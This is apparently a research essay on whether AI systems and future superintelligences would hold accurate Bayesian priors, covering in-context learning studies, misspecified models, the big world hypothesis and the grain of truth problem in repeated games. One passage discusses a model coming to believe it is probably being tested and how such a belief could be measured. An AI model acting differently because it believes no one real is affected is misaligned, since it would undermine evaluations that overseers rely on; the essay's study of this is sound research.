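The idea of an implicit prior is more useful if the system revises its forecasts roughly as Bayes' rule requires. An agent cannot learn from data it makes up, so one test is whether imagining the next observation leaves its forecast unchanged on average. Agent A in the coin example forecasts heads at 0.52 after seeing one head. If it imagines that the next toss is a head, its forecast for the following toss rises to about 0.54, and if it imagines a tail, the forecast falls to 0.50. Weighting those two cases by 0.52 and 0.48 gives 0.52 again. Statisticians call this the martingale property, and it must hold for any Bayesian who considers every order of the same data equally likely.

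Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, ran this test on models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, using artificial data from known sources. The models passed the test on short runs of imagined data, but on longer runs their forecasts drifted. Their uncertainty also did not shrink with more data in the way a Bayesian's would. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

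*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) reports a more favourable result. Its models began with biased expectations about coins and tended to ignore explicit statements of a coin's bias. Once they saw actual tosses, they updated roughly as Bayes' rule requires, and most of the remaining error came from their initial priors. The two findings are compatible, since a model could update well on real tosses and still drift when its own outputs are fed back to it. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) finds that, across five families of models with no training after pretraining, the larger and more capable models updated more consistently.

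*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeats a set of psychological experiments with GPT-4o and Claude, including one about gender and whether somebody is a pilot. In one experiment, 99% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 96% of Claude's were infinite. An infinite ratio means the evidence was impossible under one of the hypotheses, so a single observation would leave that hypothesis with zero weight, like the 0.6 coin for agent C. Claude also gave the lowest possible fairness rating every time to a person who had made this kind of Bayesian judgement. So asking a model which judgements it approves of may be a poor way to find out what prior it uses.

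Models update their probabilities most accurately when they can reason at length and run code. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) first tested whether models' probabilities were consistent with one another. A model that gives 0.6 to one outcome and 0.5 to the only alternative should be willing to pay 1.10 for a pair of bets that returns exactly 1. The paper then tested models in artificial worlds with invented classes of protein, so that they could not rely on remembered facts, and compared their posteriors with the correct ones. Models generally violated Bayes' rule when they answered directly. Modern reasoning models could calculate the exact posterior in the simpler worlds and stayed consistent over ten or more observations. With code, they also came close to the correct posterior in worlds where no exact formula exists.

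This makes it hard to argue that a superintelligence would be unable to follow Bayes' rule. But Filbry and colleagues supplied the prior themselves, because a posterior is only correct relative to some prior. Their experiment therefore doesn't show what priors the models would use if none were supplied. Tests that check only for consistency don't show this either. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), for example, extends the martingale test to ordinary questions by checking whether a model's probabilities for the possible answers stay constant on average as it reads its own output. Agents A and B would both pass this test even though they disagree about the bet.

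Filbry and colleagues also had models play a version of Twenty Questions in which the answer could be any animal. No model can list a probability for every animal, so each kept a shortlist, which it filtered and extended after every reply. An animal that wasn't on the shortlist had a probability of zero until the model added it, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine when or how to add an animal.

### Assumptions about other agents

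Liu and colleagues found in 2024 that language models assume people are more rational than they really are, even though the models learn from human writing.

A simple game shows how a model can lose by assuming that people are more rational than they are. Many players each choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. Perfectly rational players who expect the same of everyone else will all choose 0. If real players average 30, the winning number is 20, and a model that assumes perfect rationality loses. If the game is repeated, the model would discover its mistake within a few rounds, provided that it gives some weight to less rational opponents. Newer models may no longer have this bias, but it shows that training on a large amount of text about people does not guarantee a realistic prior about them.

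The training procedure can add assumptions that aren't in the data. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that standard reinforcement learning improves a policy using past experience, as if the environment would stay the same. But the environment changes when other agents are learning too. Suppose a seller learns that a price of $10 earned the most last month. If a rival has since learned to charge $9, $10 may no longer be the best price. Some newer methods estimate how an agent's actions affect what others learn, but they often assume that the others aren't making the same kind of estimate. An agent trained this way could behave as if it were the only one acting strategically.

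A model's belief about whether it is being tested is also a belief about other agents, because someone has to set the test and decide what counts as success. Training could give a model a very high prior that it is being tested. If 99% of an agent's practice tasks were artificial, and it then saw evidence ten times as likely in real work as in a test, its odds of being in a test would fall from 99:1 to about 10:1. It would still be 91% confident that nothing real was at stake. This resembles Matolcsi's example of a system that believes it is in a simulation, except that the tests do exist and the agent has seen many of them.

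It is hard to measure how strongly a model believes it is being tested. A researcher can ask the model, but people rarely ask that during ordinary work, so the question is itself evidence of a test. The researcher could instead compare the model's behaviour in obvious tests and in realistic ones. A difference would suggest that the model had noticed some cue, but identical behaviour could mean either that it had noticed nothing or that it didn't care. Even an accurate measurement of today's models would not carry over to a system trained differently, because the prior depends heavily on the mix of training tasks.

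### Whether training would bring priors together

Superintelligences from separate training runs might still end up with much the same prior, because they would learn from overlapping records of the same world and their developers would discard designs that predicted badly. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives two further reasons to expect similar agents. Several AIs may be instances of one base model, and systems that face similar problems may independently arrive at similar solutions. A very capable system could also examine its own forecasts and correct the bad ones. The trend towards more consistent updating in larger models and the results of Filbry and colleagues give this view some support.

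But systems that update consistently can still disagree, and developers can select only for what their tests measure. On ordinary data, a developer would have almost no reason to prefer the ideal predictor to the altered one in Li and Teng's proof. In a mild real example, the transformers and LSTMs made nearly the same forecasts at the training length but different ones on longer sequences.

Mingard and colleagues provide more direct evidence that chance events in training can have lasting effects. They trained the same network on the same 64 inputs from 1,000 random starting points. The networks all fit the training data perfectly but learned many different functions, which disagreed on unseen inputs. A strong bias towards simplicity reduced the errors on simple targets, so the path of training mattered less there. The bias helped much less on complex targets, and the behaviour of other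 superintelligences is unlikely to be a simple target.

Self-correction has a similar limit, because a system has to use its current beliefs to judge which of them need correcting. It can find contradictions and failed forecasts, but it would miss a mistaken belief that is consistent with everything so far. It might also favour the beliefs it already has. *Martingale Score* (2025) proposes a way to detect this bias. A Bayesian agent cannot predict which way new evidence will move it, so if a model's starting belief predicts the direction of its later revisions, the model is not responding only to the evidence. The score can show that a model consistently becomes more confident in its first opinion, but not whether that opinion was reasonable.

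More data would eventually settle many of these disagreements. Soto worried that new systems might make binding choices before then, while some of their beliefs still rested on little evidence. Suppose one system starts out 90% sure that a rival type of AI keeps its agreements, and another is 10% sure. Each agreement the rival keeps doubles the odds that it is reliable. After three kept agreements, the first system is about 99% confident and the second is at 47%. If each had to make a permanent decision about the rival at that point, they could easily choose differently, although four more kept agreements would have brought the second system to 93%.

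I expect trained systems to come to agree about subjects where they have plenty of data and get quick feedback on their errors, such as physics or the behaviour of ordinary software.

 

The first superintelligences will be trained before any records exist of dealings between superintelligences. To learn somewhat more about whether such systems would share expectations about these dealings, researchers could train several large models on the same data from different random starts, then compare their forecasts about kinds of agent that the data barely mention. Even close agreement would not show that the forecasts were right. Copies of one base model, for example, would probably agree about a great deal from the start, but they would also share that model's mistakes.

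## Missing hypotheses and the complexity of the world

An agent whose prior leaves out the truth usually still becomes confident in a false hypothesis. Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent's prior allows only two probabilities of heads, 0.3 and 0.6, with equal weight on each. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 2, and each tail multiplies them by 4/7. A head and a tail together multiply them by 8/7, so after 100 tosses with 50 heads the odds are (8/7)^50, or about 800 to 1, in favour of 0.6.

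The agent now values a ticket that pays $1 on heads at almost 60 cents. If somebody sells these tickets for 55 cents, the agent keeps buying them, expecting to gain about 5 cents on each but losing 5 cents on average. More tosses don't help, because after 1,000 typical ones the agent's odds for 0.6 are about 10^29 to 1.

The agent would have done better with no data. Before the first toss it forecasts heads at 0.45, so it would turn the ticket down. It starts buying only after about 26 tosses. If it had kept fixed weights of two thirds on the 0.6 hypothesis and one third on the 0.3 hypothesis, it would have forecast heads at 0.5 on every toss. But Bayes' rule moves the weight towards the single hypothesis that fits best, and here that hypothesis gives worse forecasts than a blend of the two.

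### What a misspecified posterior settles on

Statisticians measure how badly a hypothesis fits with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the true probability of an outcome x is p(x) and the hypothesis gives it q(x), the divergence is:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x) / q(x))

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average gap between the log-probabilities that the truth and the hypothesis assign to what happens, and it is zero only when the two agree. For a fair coin, it is 0.0204 for the 0.6 hypothesis and 0.0872 for the 0.3 hypothesis. The difference, 0.0668, is what each toss adds on average to the logarithm of the odds in favor of the 0.6 hypothesis. A hundred tosses add 6.68 on average, which multiplies the odds by e^6.68, or about 800.

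Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions a misspecified agent's posterior ends up confined to a particular set of hypotheses, which for independent observations are those with the smallest divergence from the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to much richer hypothesis classes and gave conditions that determine how fast the posterior concentrates.

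Berk showed that when several hypotheses tie for closest to the truth, the posterior need not converge. For example, a coin might be fair while the agent considers only the first section's two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 0.4 or 0.6. The odds then depend only on the surplus of heads over tails, which never settles. After 10,000 tosses, there is about an 86% chance that the agent favors one hypothesis by more than 1,000 to 1. If it keeps watching, it will become just as sure of the other hypothesis, and then switch back.

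The hypothesis that is closest in this sense may not be useful for the decision at hand. Suppose a coin lands on its edge once in 1,000 tosses and is otherwise fair. Under one hypothesis, heads and tails are equally likely and the edge is impossible. Under a second, heads has a chance of 0.6 and the edge has its true chance. The first time the coin lands on its edge, the agent rules out the first hypothesis and is left with the second, which will lose it money when it bets on heads. Even if the first hypothesis gave the edge a chance of one in a hundred trillion, the agent would still come to favor the second in the long run. In *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, a review of the statistical literature, Jewson (2026) traces this sensitivity to the logarithm, which makes the penalty grow without limit as the probability assigned to an observed event approaches zero.

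Jewson also explains that, under regularity conditions, a misspecified agent's posterior still narrows around the closest hypothesis, but its width is no longer a reliable guide to the likely error. For example, an agent that reads ten copies of every report of a coin toss and treats them as ten separate tosses would estimate the chance of heads as well as any other agent, but it would think it had ten times as much data as it does. Its 95% intervals would contain the true chance only about 46% of the time.

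One fix is to raise every likelihood to a power w, which statisticians call the learning rate. In this example, w = 0.1 corrects the problem because it makes ten copies count as one. Usually nobody knows the right value beforehand, and a single value generally can't correct the uncertainty about every quantity.

A misspecified Bayesian still has one guarantee. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the hypotheses as experts and the weights as the agent's trust in them. If an expert starts with weight w, the agent's total logarithmic loss never exceeds that expert's by more than log(1/w). In the first coin example, this margin is ln 2, or about 0.69, however long the agent plays. But the guarantee only ensures that the agent soon forecasts about as well as the 0.6 hypothesis, and that hypothesis's forecasts lead it to buy the tickets.

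Demski and Garrabrant list other things that can go wrong without realizability. The agent's probabilities may be badly calibrated, its estimates of averages and hidden quantities may be far off, and it may get causes wrong. Suppose that in every hypothesis an agent considers, either ice cream sales cause drownings or drownings cause ice cream sales, and none includes hot weather. The agent could predict drownings quite well from sales and then ban ice cream to prevent them, which wouldn't work. Existing proofs that AIXI or its variants act well all assume realizability, so they don't cover this agent.

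### When adding hypotheses makes things worse

A designer can fix these problems by adding hypotheses to the prior if one of the additions is true or close enough to it. But Grünwald and van Ommen found that adding hypotheses can also make things worse, even with one of the most widely used models in statistics (*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, 2014; shorter, revised version 2017).

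Their agent had to predict a number y from up to 50 inputs, of which only four mattered. Under each of its hypotheses, y was a weighted sum of some of the inputs plus random noise that was equally strong everywhere. This was true in the control experiment, and ordinary Bayesian updating worked very well. In the other experiment, about half the data points had no noise, with y and every input exactly zero, while the rest had more noise than in the control. The noiseless points look helpful because they lie exactly on the line that the agent should learn.

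With the extra inputs, the posterior moved towards hypotheses that used many irrelevant ones, and the agent predicted y poorly and underestimated its errors. This happened even though the hypothesis class contained the correct weighted sum, which would have given the best possible predictions of y. The agent recovered with very large samples, but this took much longer with 100 possible inputs than with 50. When the noise really was uniform, the extra inputs made essentially no difference.

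As in the coin example, the problem arises because a blend of hypotheses can behave differently from any single one. No single hypothesis allows the noise to vary. But if many complicated curves pass through the noiseless point and spread out elsewhere, their average forecast is confident at that point and unsure everywhere else, which matches how the noise varies in the data. The blend therefore gets an excellent logarithmic score, better than that of the best single hypothesis, even though its predictions of y are bad.

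Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes method, which chooses the learning rate from the data, did nearly as well as ordinary updating when the hypotheses were right and far better when they were wrong. They describe their set-up as "evilly chosen" and say that how often such failures occur in real data needs more study. Their results suggest, but don't prove, that with an unlimited number of inputs the agent would never recover. The experiment is therefore a counterexample to the idea that a broader prior is always safer, but it doesn't show how often a broader prior does harm.

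### How quickly the possibilities multiply

A designer who wanted to leave nothing out would face a more basic problem, because even in a tiny world the length of a full description grows exponentially with the number of actions taken. Suppose an agent has two possible actions and receives one of two percepts after each. If the environment is deterministic, a full description has to state the percept that follows each possible sequence of actions. There are 2 sequences of one action, 4 of two actions, and so on up to 2^T sequences of T actions. At one bit each, the description takes 2 + 4 + … + 2^T = 2^(T+1) − 2 bits.

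| Steps | Bits needed to specify the environment |
|---|---|
| 3 | 14 |
| 10 | 2,046 |
| 20 | about 2.1 million |
| 40 | about 2.2 trillion |

There are therefore 2^2,046 different ten-step environments, a number with 616 digits. A memory of N bits has 2^N possible states, so it can distinguish at most 2^N hypotheses. An agent that could come to believe in any one of the ten-step environments would need at least 2,046 bits of memory. For forty steps it would need about 275 gigabytes, and each further step would double that. Percepts with more than two values, or environments that involve chance, would require even more memory. The same kind of counting applies to an opponent's strategies.

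Even with enough memory, the agent would still have to learn. In one run of ten steps it sees only 10 of the 2,046 bits. If it starts with equal weight on every environment, it can't infer anything about the other bits from those ten, and it forecasts every new percept at 50% whatever has happened so far. The limit on mistakes from the first section, log₂(1/c), is 2,046 here, so it doesn't constrain an agent that makes only ten predictions. To learn anything, an agent has to favour some environments over others before it has evidence, and it will do badly in some of those it neglects.

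A more powerful agent has more memory, but that helps only if the world's complexity grows more slowly. *Learning in a Small/Big World*, an economic theory paper first posted in 2020, formalizes this with a decision maker who has to find out which of N states the world is in, using a memory with M possible states. The paper calls a world small if M grows faster than N, in which case learning approaches the Bayesian ideal. In a big world, N grows at least as fast as M, so the memory available per state doesn't increase, and under a further assumption the decision maker eventually does worse than before, despite having more memory in total.

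For example, suppose a system's memory grows from 1,000 states to a million. If the world grows from 100 states to 10,000, the number of memory states per world state rises from 10 to 100, and learning should improve. If the world instead grows from 1,000 states to a million, that ratio stays at 1. So whether a superintelligence's prior would be adequate depends on both its size and how complicated its surroundings become as it grows, and those surroundings might include other systems that are growing too.

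### Agents inside the world they model

Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent larger than its world could hold an exact model of it and think through the consequences of every action. If it were uncertain, it could hold every possible version of the world in mind at once. An embedded agent, which is part of its world, can't do these things in any straightforward way. An exact model of the world would have to include an exact model of the agent, which alone would be as big as the agent.

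A program can contain its own source code, so an agent might have a complete description of its own design. But a complete record of its current state would include the contents of its memory. Unless that memory was very repetitive, the record would leave no room for anything else, including a description of the rest of the world.

The agent could still leave out the details and store only the laws. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Embedded World-Models* (2018), a web version of part of the same work, notes that a small agent might know the exact physics and starting state of its universe but be able to work out the consequences only very roughly. The Game of Life is an extreme case, since its rule fits in a few bytes but its patterns can be as complicated as any computation. To use Bayes' rule, the agent needs the probability that each hypothesis gives to the observations.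 If it can't calculate that probability, it can't tell whether the observations count for or against the hypothesis, so having the true hypothesis on its list might not help.

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from one's own beliefs. MIRI explains why an agent can't handle it simply by putting a prior on mathematical statements and updating whenever it proves one. No computable set of probabilities is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory, so the prior contains no correct hypothesis. As the agent proves more statements, its beliefs can swing wildly instead of approaching sensible estimates.

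It is also unclear which worlds an embedded agent should consider. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that such an agent should consider only worlds that contain it, but they leave open how to identify those worlds and what it would mean to prefer the simpler ones.

### The big world hypothesis

In 2024, the reinforcement learning researchers Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton generalized this mismatch in size into the big world hypothesis, which holds that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. Better hardware won't necessarily close the gap, because better sensors also give an agent more to explain. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that a modern smartphone camera can produce more data in a week than OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

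If the hypothesis is right, an agent may do better by continually revising a rough model than by settling on a final one. Suppose an agent assumes that a coin's chance of heads never changes, and has seen 5,000 heads in 10,000 tosses. The chance then rises to 0.9, and 90 of the next 100 tosses land heads. Using Laplace's rule, the agent still puts the chance of heads at about 0.504. An agent that remembers only the last 100 tosses would put it at about 0.89 using the same rule. The first agent has more information and updates correctly given its prior, but its forecast is worse because that prior rules out change.

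Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) give a formal version of the big world hypothesis in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. Their world is a computation like the Game of Life, and the agent is a machine running in a finite part of it. However large the agent is, its internal state is made up of a finite number of cells, so it can't produce some patterns of behaviour. They define the agent's interactivity as the complexity of its future behaviour minus the complexity that remains once its past is known. An agent therefore scores highly if its behaviour is complex but learnable from its history. They prove that an agent seeking a practical version of this score is limited by its capacity and does worse if it stops learning.

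The proof depends on that goal. An agent that only wanted to keep a room at 20 degrees might learn everything it needed within a week and lose nothing if it then stopped learning. Lewandowski and colleagues describe the link between interactivity and a general ability to adapt as speculative.

Their experiments tested whether neural networks could sustain interactivity. Each agent observed only its own actions, and it had to choose actions that a forecaster could predict easily if it was still learning but not if it had stopped. Deep networks with purely linear layers managed this, and their interactivity rose greatly with depth and slightly with width. Deep networks with a standard nonlinear component, the ReLU, collapsed and produced actions with no predictable structure. This is some evidence that common designs have trouble adapting indefinitely. But the experiments included no outside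 world, so they can't show how much larger the real world is than a real agent.

### Why a small model might be enough

The count of environments includes every arbitrary table of percepts, and almost none of those tables resemble the world. Some environments are easy to describe, such as "each percept repeats the last action", which takes six words at any length. But fewer than 2^100 of the 2^2,046 ten-step environments have a description shorter than 100 bits, so nearly all of them have no short description. Physicists have found compact laws that cover an enormous range of events, and the bias of neural networks towards simple functions would help little if the tasks people care about weren't fairly simple too.

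*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the platonic representation hypothesis, which builds on the observation that the internal representations of vision and language models become more alike as developers scale them up. If these representations are converging on the process that generates reality, an agent trained inside such a model might need no further learning when it enters the real world. The convergence is evidence that the models capture real structure, but it doesn't show that they capture all of it, because models trained on similar data could also share the same gaps.

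Simple laws also leave the agent a lot to find out. It has to predict what its sensors will report, which depends on where it is, what is nearby and what those things will do. An agent that knew all of physics would still need a separate model of the company it was negotiating with.

A superintelligence could use a coarse model of the world. People get by with ideas such as tables, prices and promises, without tracking atoms. MIRI regards such high-level models as unavoidable for an embedded agent, and notes that models at different levels may contradict each other. The agent then has to work out whether a contradiction is a harmless result of approximation or a sign that one of the models needs serious revision.

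In the coin example, an agent that is sure of the 0.6 hypothesis makes a mistake only when a ticket costs between 50 and 60 cents, since it correctly buys below that range and declines above it. If prices were spread evenly between 0 and $1, it would choose wrongly one time in ten and lose only half a cent per offer on average. But a seller who knew what the agent believed would charge 59 cents every time, and the agent would lose 9 cents per ticket. The same gap in the prior therefore costs the agent 18 times as much when a seller sets the price to exploit it. Coarse models work well for complex systems such as weather or machinery, but much less well when other agents can choose which predictions the agent has to rely on.

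### Leaving room for something else

An agent could also admit that its list is incomplete. The philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony proposed in 1970 that scientists reserve some prior weight for a catch-all hypothesis that none of the theories they have named is true. The agent with the two coin hypotheses might then put 45% on each of them and 10% on "something else".

The catch-all hypothesis, "something else", doesn't specify a probability of heads, which the agent needs to update on a toss. The agent could spread the catch-all's 10% evenly over every chance of heads between 0 and 1. That works well here. The catch-all's weight rises to about 18% after 100 tosses with 50 heads, and to about 98% after 400 tosses with 200 heads. The agent then forecasts heads at close to 0.5 and stops buying the tickets.

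But the catch-all is now itself an ordinary hypothesis, and it assumes that the tosses are independent. If the coin alternated between heads and tails, the agent would keep forecasting 0.5 forever, despite the simple pattern. A wider catch-all might include alternating coins, but it would miss something else. The universal prior is the widest anyone has written down, and it is uncomputable.

An agent that leaves its catch-all vague has to decide what to do when it thinks of a new hypothesis. John Earman, in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992), considered giving the new theory a share of the catch-all's weight, but objected that later theories would start with less and less, until new ones had hardly any chance. If the catch-all begins at 10% and each new theory takes half of what remains, the first gets 5% and the tenth about 0.01%. Suppose the agent is otherwise almost certain that the coin's bias is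 0.6, and then thinks of the possibility that the coin is fair. If the fair hypothesis starts at 5%, it would take about 140 further tosses to become as probable as 0.6, and if it starts at 0.01%, about 450. The delay is a nuisance if the agent has plenty of time, but could be decisive if it has to act soon.

The agent might be able to skip the wait by checking the new hypothesis against tosses it has already seen, but only if it kept a record of them. An agent that saved memory by storing only its current weights may have discarded the evidence that would support the new hypothesis.

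Economists and philosophers study this kind of change as growing awareness. In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called reverse Bayesianism. When an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it should leave the relative weights of the old ones unchanged. The coin agent would keep its odds of 800 to 1 between 0.6 and 0.3 and take the fair coin's weight from both in proportion. The rule doesn't determine how much weight the fair coin should get, which is usually what matters most for the next decision.

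Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue that even the relative weights should sometimes change. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when your partner claimed to be working late. You suspect an affair and doubt that they are just friends. Then somebody suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for you, which you hadn't considered. An affair should now seem less likely compared with their being just friends, although you had considered both possibilities from the start.

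A defender of the rule could reply that "just friends" has turned out to cover two cases, with a party and without one, and that the odds of an affair relative to friendship without a party haven't changed. This reply works only if the agent divides its old possibilities in the right way after the discovery. Two agents with the same evidence could divide them differently and reach different beliefs.

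A catch-all can be useful even when nobody knows what is in it. An agent could count how often past events fell outside everything it had considered. If this happened in 5 of its last 100 projects, 5% would be a reasonable first guess for the next project, provided that project is similar. The agent still wouldn't know whether the surprise would be good or bad, but it would have a reason to prefer actions it can undo.

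Soto considered this reply in the exchange that prompted the question about superintelligences' priors. He granted that an agent does better if its prior includes the hypothesis that the prior is missing a lot, but he said that the prior has to end somewhere, and he expected it to end long before the agent knew enough to make any permanent commitment. The prior of any agent with a finite memory does have to end somewhere, because each catch-all either makes definite predictions, and so can be wrong in ways it doesn't allow for, or makes none and can't be updated. Soto's expectation that it would end too early is a judgement about how much an agent would need to know, and he acknowledged that other people might disagree with it. A preference for reversible actions would partly address his worry if the agent can safely wait, but it helps much less if a rival may commit itself first.

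## Why other reasoners are hard to include in a prior

Another agent adds many more possibilities to the world than an object does, because its behaviour may depend on everything it has seen. Suppose a game has ten rounds, and in each round every player chooses one of two actions and then sees what everyone chose. A deterministic strategy specifies an action for every situation the player could face. With one opponent, there is one situation in the first round, two in the second, four in the third, and so on, up to 512 in the tenth. The player's own past actions don't add situations, since the strategy already determines them. There are 1,023 situations in total, and it takes one bit to specify the action in each. With two opponents, each round can go four ways instead of two, so the total grows much faster.

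| Players | Bits needed to specify one player's strategy |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,023 |
| 3 | 349,525 |
| 4 | 153,391,689 |

An agent in the three-player game also has two opponents to model, which doubles the description to 699,050 bits.

A simplicity prior makes this count less of a problem, because it gives almost no weight to strategies that only a huge table could describe. "Copy the opponent's last action" is a complete strategy for a game of any length. If a 50-bit program for it has a prior weight of 2^(−50), the limit from the first section means an agent will mispredict it at most 50 times. This doesn't help in a ten-round game, but it is a strong guarantee over thousands of rounds.

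A strategy with a short description can still be hard to predict. One example is "Work out what the other player will do, then choose the best reply." To predict an opponent that follows this rule, an agent has to reproduce the opponent's reasoning, and some of that reasoning is about the agent.

### Opponents that improve too

Greater intelligence would help with such reasoning, but the opponent might become more intelligent as well. Soto made a similar argument in the discussion below his 2024 post. He accepted that superintelligences will probably solve many problems that look impossible to people, as long as the difficulty is fixed, as it is in beating a human at Go. Beating a copy of oneself at Go gets harder as the player improves, because the copy improves too. The difficulty would stop growing only if some program that could run in our universe played Go perfectly.

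Soto was mainly concerned with whether superintelligences would reach Pareto-optimal outcomes, in which nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. He thought this was more like playing against a copy of oneself than like a task of fixed difficulty, because more capable agents would find more reliable ways to coordinate but also cleverer ways to get a larger share for themselves. One reply is that agents may get better at coordinating much faster than they get better at trickery, so that those above some level of ability would coordinate easily. Soto allowed for this, but he noted that it is an additional assumption, which isn't needed for a task of fixed difficulty.

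Go is an unfavourable example because one player's win is the other's loss. If two copies of an agent were trying to meet in a city without having agreed on a place, each improvement would help both. Most interactions between agents involve some competition and some cooperation, so the strength of Soto's argument depends on how much the agents' interests conflict.

### The regress of mutual prediction

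A second difficulty would remain even if both agents had unlimited memory and time. Suppose two programs can read each other's source code, and each decides what to do by running the other and choosing the best reply. The first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on without end, so neither ever acts. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) explains that this method works when the other player's program finishes on its own, but not when every player uses it.

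Game theorists usually stop the regress by assuming a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others. Wyeth and colleagues object that this assumption doesn't explain why players who learn by Bayes' rule would arrive at any particular equilibrium.

The Bayesian alternative gives each player a prior over the others' strategies and lets it learn which they use. A prior has a grain of truth if it gives positive weight to the strategies the others actually use. But if the others are Bayesians too, they play best responses to their own priors. So to guarantee a grain of truth, each player's hypothesis class, the set of strategies its prior gives positive weight, has to contain the best responses to priors over that same class. The grain of truth problem is to find a reasonably large class with this property.

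Two simple classes of strategies contain their own best responses, but neither is useful. The first contains only one equilibrium strategy for each player, which leaves the players with nothing to learn. The second contains every possible strategy for an endless game, but there are uncountably many of these, and a prior can give positive weight to only countably many hypotheses.

### What a grain of truth would achieve

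In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993), Kalai and Lehrer proved that a grain of truth is enough for players to learn to predict one another. The players repeat a game forever. Each knows its own payoffs, sees everybody's actions, and maximises its expected payoff under its beliefs about the others' strategies. If those beliefs are compatible with the strategies the others actually use, the players' forecasts become accurate. Play also eventually stays arbitrarily close to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain more than a tiny amount by switching strategies. The players don't need to know each other's payoffs or assume that anyone else is rational.

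The compatibility condition is the condition in Blackwell and Dubins's theorem from the first section, applied to the course of play. A prior meets it whenever it gives positive weight to the others' true strategies.

Kalai and Lehrer's example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect every round. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A payoff one round later counts 0.9 times as much. The class contains only "grim trigger" strategies, which cooperate until a chosen round or the opponent's first defection, and then defect forever. One of these strategies never defects first.

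Suppose player A thinks its opponent is playing either the strategy that never defects first or the one that defects from round 4. A's total discounted payoffs are as follows.

| A's strategy | Opponent never defects first | Opponent defects from round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Never defect first | 30.0 | 14.7 |
| Defect from round 3 | 17.0 | 17.0 |
| Defect from round 4 | 18.3 | 15.4 |

If A gives the second opponent a weight of 10%, never defecting first has an expected value of about 28.5 and is clearly the best choice. If A gives it more than about 85%, A does better to defect one round before the opponent would. Both replies are in the class. After any defection, every strategy in the class defects for ever, so A should do so too. A therefore only has to choose when to defect first, if at all, and there is a grim-trigger strategy for each choice. The class contains a best reply to any prior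 over it, so two Bayesian players always have a grain of truth about each other. They will either cooperate for ever or both defect from some round on. If they cooperate, neither will ever find out whether the other would have forgiven a defection.

However, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that the class loses this property if it also includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last action. Suppose that payoffs now halve each round, and A is nearly certain that it faces tit-for-tat. Cooperating throughout is worth 6, and so is defecting throughout. A's best strategy is to alternate between defecting and cooperating, which is worth about 6.7 because A collects 5 every other round. That strategy is neither tit-for-tat nor a grim trigger, so it is outside the class. If the designer adds it,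 the best reply to a belief that includes it may again be outside the class. Leike and colleagues describe this as typical, since a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environments it considers.

### Every strategy has an opposite

The first section suggested that a rival might have a reason to do the opposite of what an agent forecasts. In the game of matching pennies, one player has such a reason. Two players each show heads or tails. One of them, the matcher, wins a dollar from the other if the coins match and loses a dollar to the other if they don't. The only equilibrium of a single round is for both to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability.

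*Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar 2003, final version 2005) considers two players who start with a broad and reasonable-looking prior. Each is certain that the other shows heads with some fixed chance, independently in each round, but has no idea what the chance is. If the opponent behaved this way, the player would learn the chance. But neither does, because the best reply to such a belief is to pick one side with certainty, based on which side the opponent has shown more often.

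For instance, let both players forecast with Laplace's rule and choose heads in a tie. Their first ten rounds go like this:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matcher | H | H | H | T | T | T | T | T | T | T |
| Opponent | H | T | T | T | T | T | H | H | H | H |

Before round 10, the matcher puts the chance of heads at 45%, although the opponent is certain to show heads. Each player's actions come in long runs that the other's prior rules out. Over thousands of rounds, both will show heads about half the time, so an observer who looked only at the averages might think they had reached equilibrium. Nachbar remarks that it is as if each player were certain of being more sophisticated than the other.

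This failure is an instance of a more general theorem, which Nachbar (1997) proved in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*. He showed that no "neutral" class of strategies can both let players learn to predict one another whenever both use strategies from the class and contain a best response for each player. The theorem covers many repeated two-player games in which neither player has an action that is always at least as good as the alternatives. For some of these games, including matching pennies, it holds however patient the players are, and for the rest it requires them to be sufficiently impatient.

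Under the definition in Nachbar's 1996 draft, a neutral class of strategies must not depend on the payoffs and must treat the players and the actions alike. It must contain trivial variants of each of its strategies, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped. For each strategy that randomises, it must also contain a deterministic strategy that only takes actions the randomising one might have chosen. The set of all strategies that a finite program can carry out is neutral, and so is the set of strategies that look back at most a fixed number of rounds.

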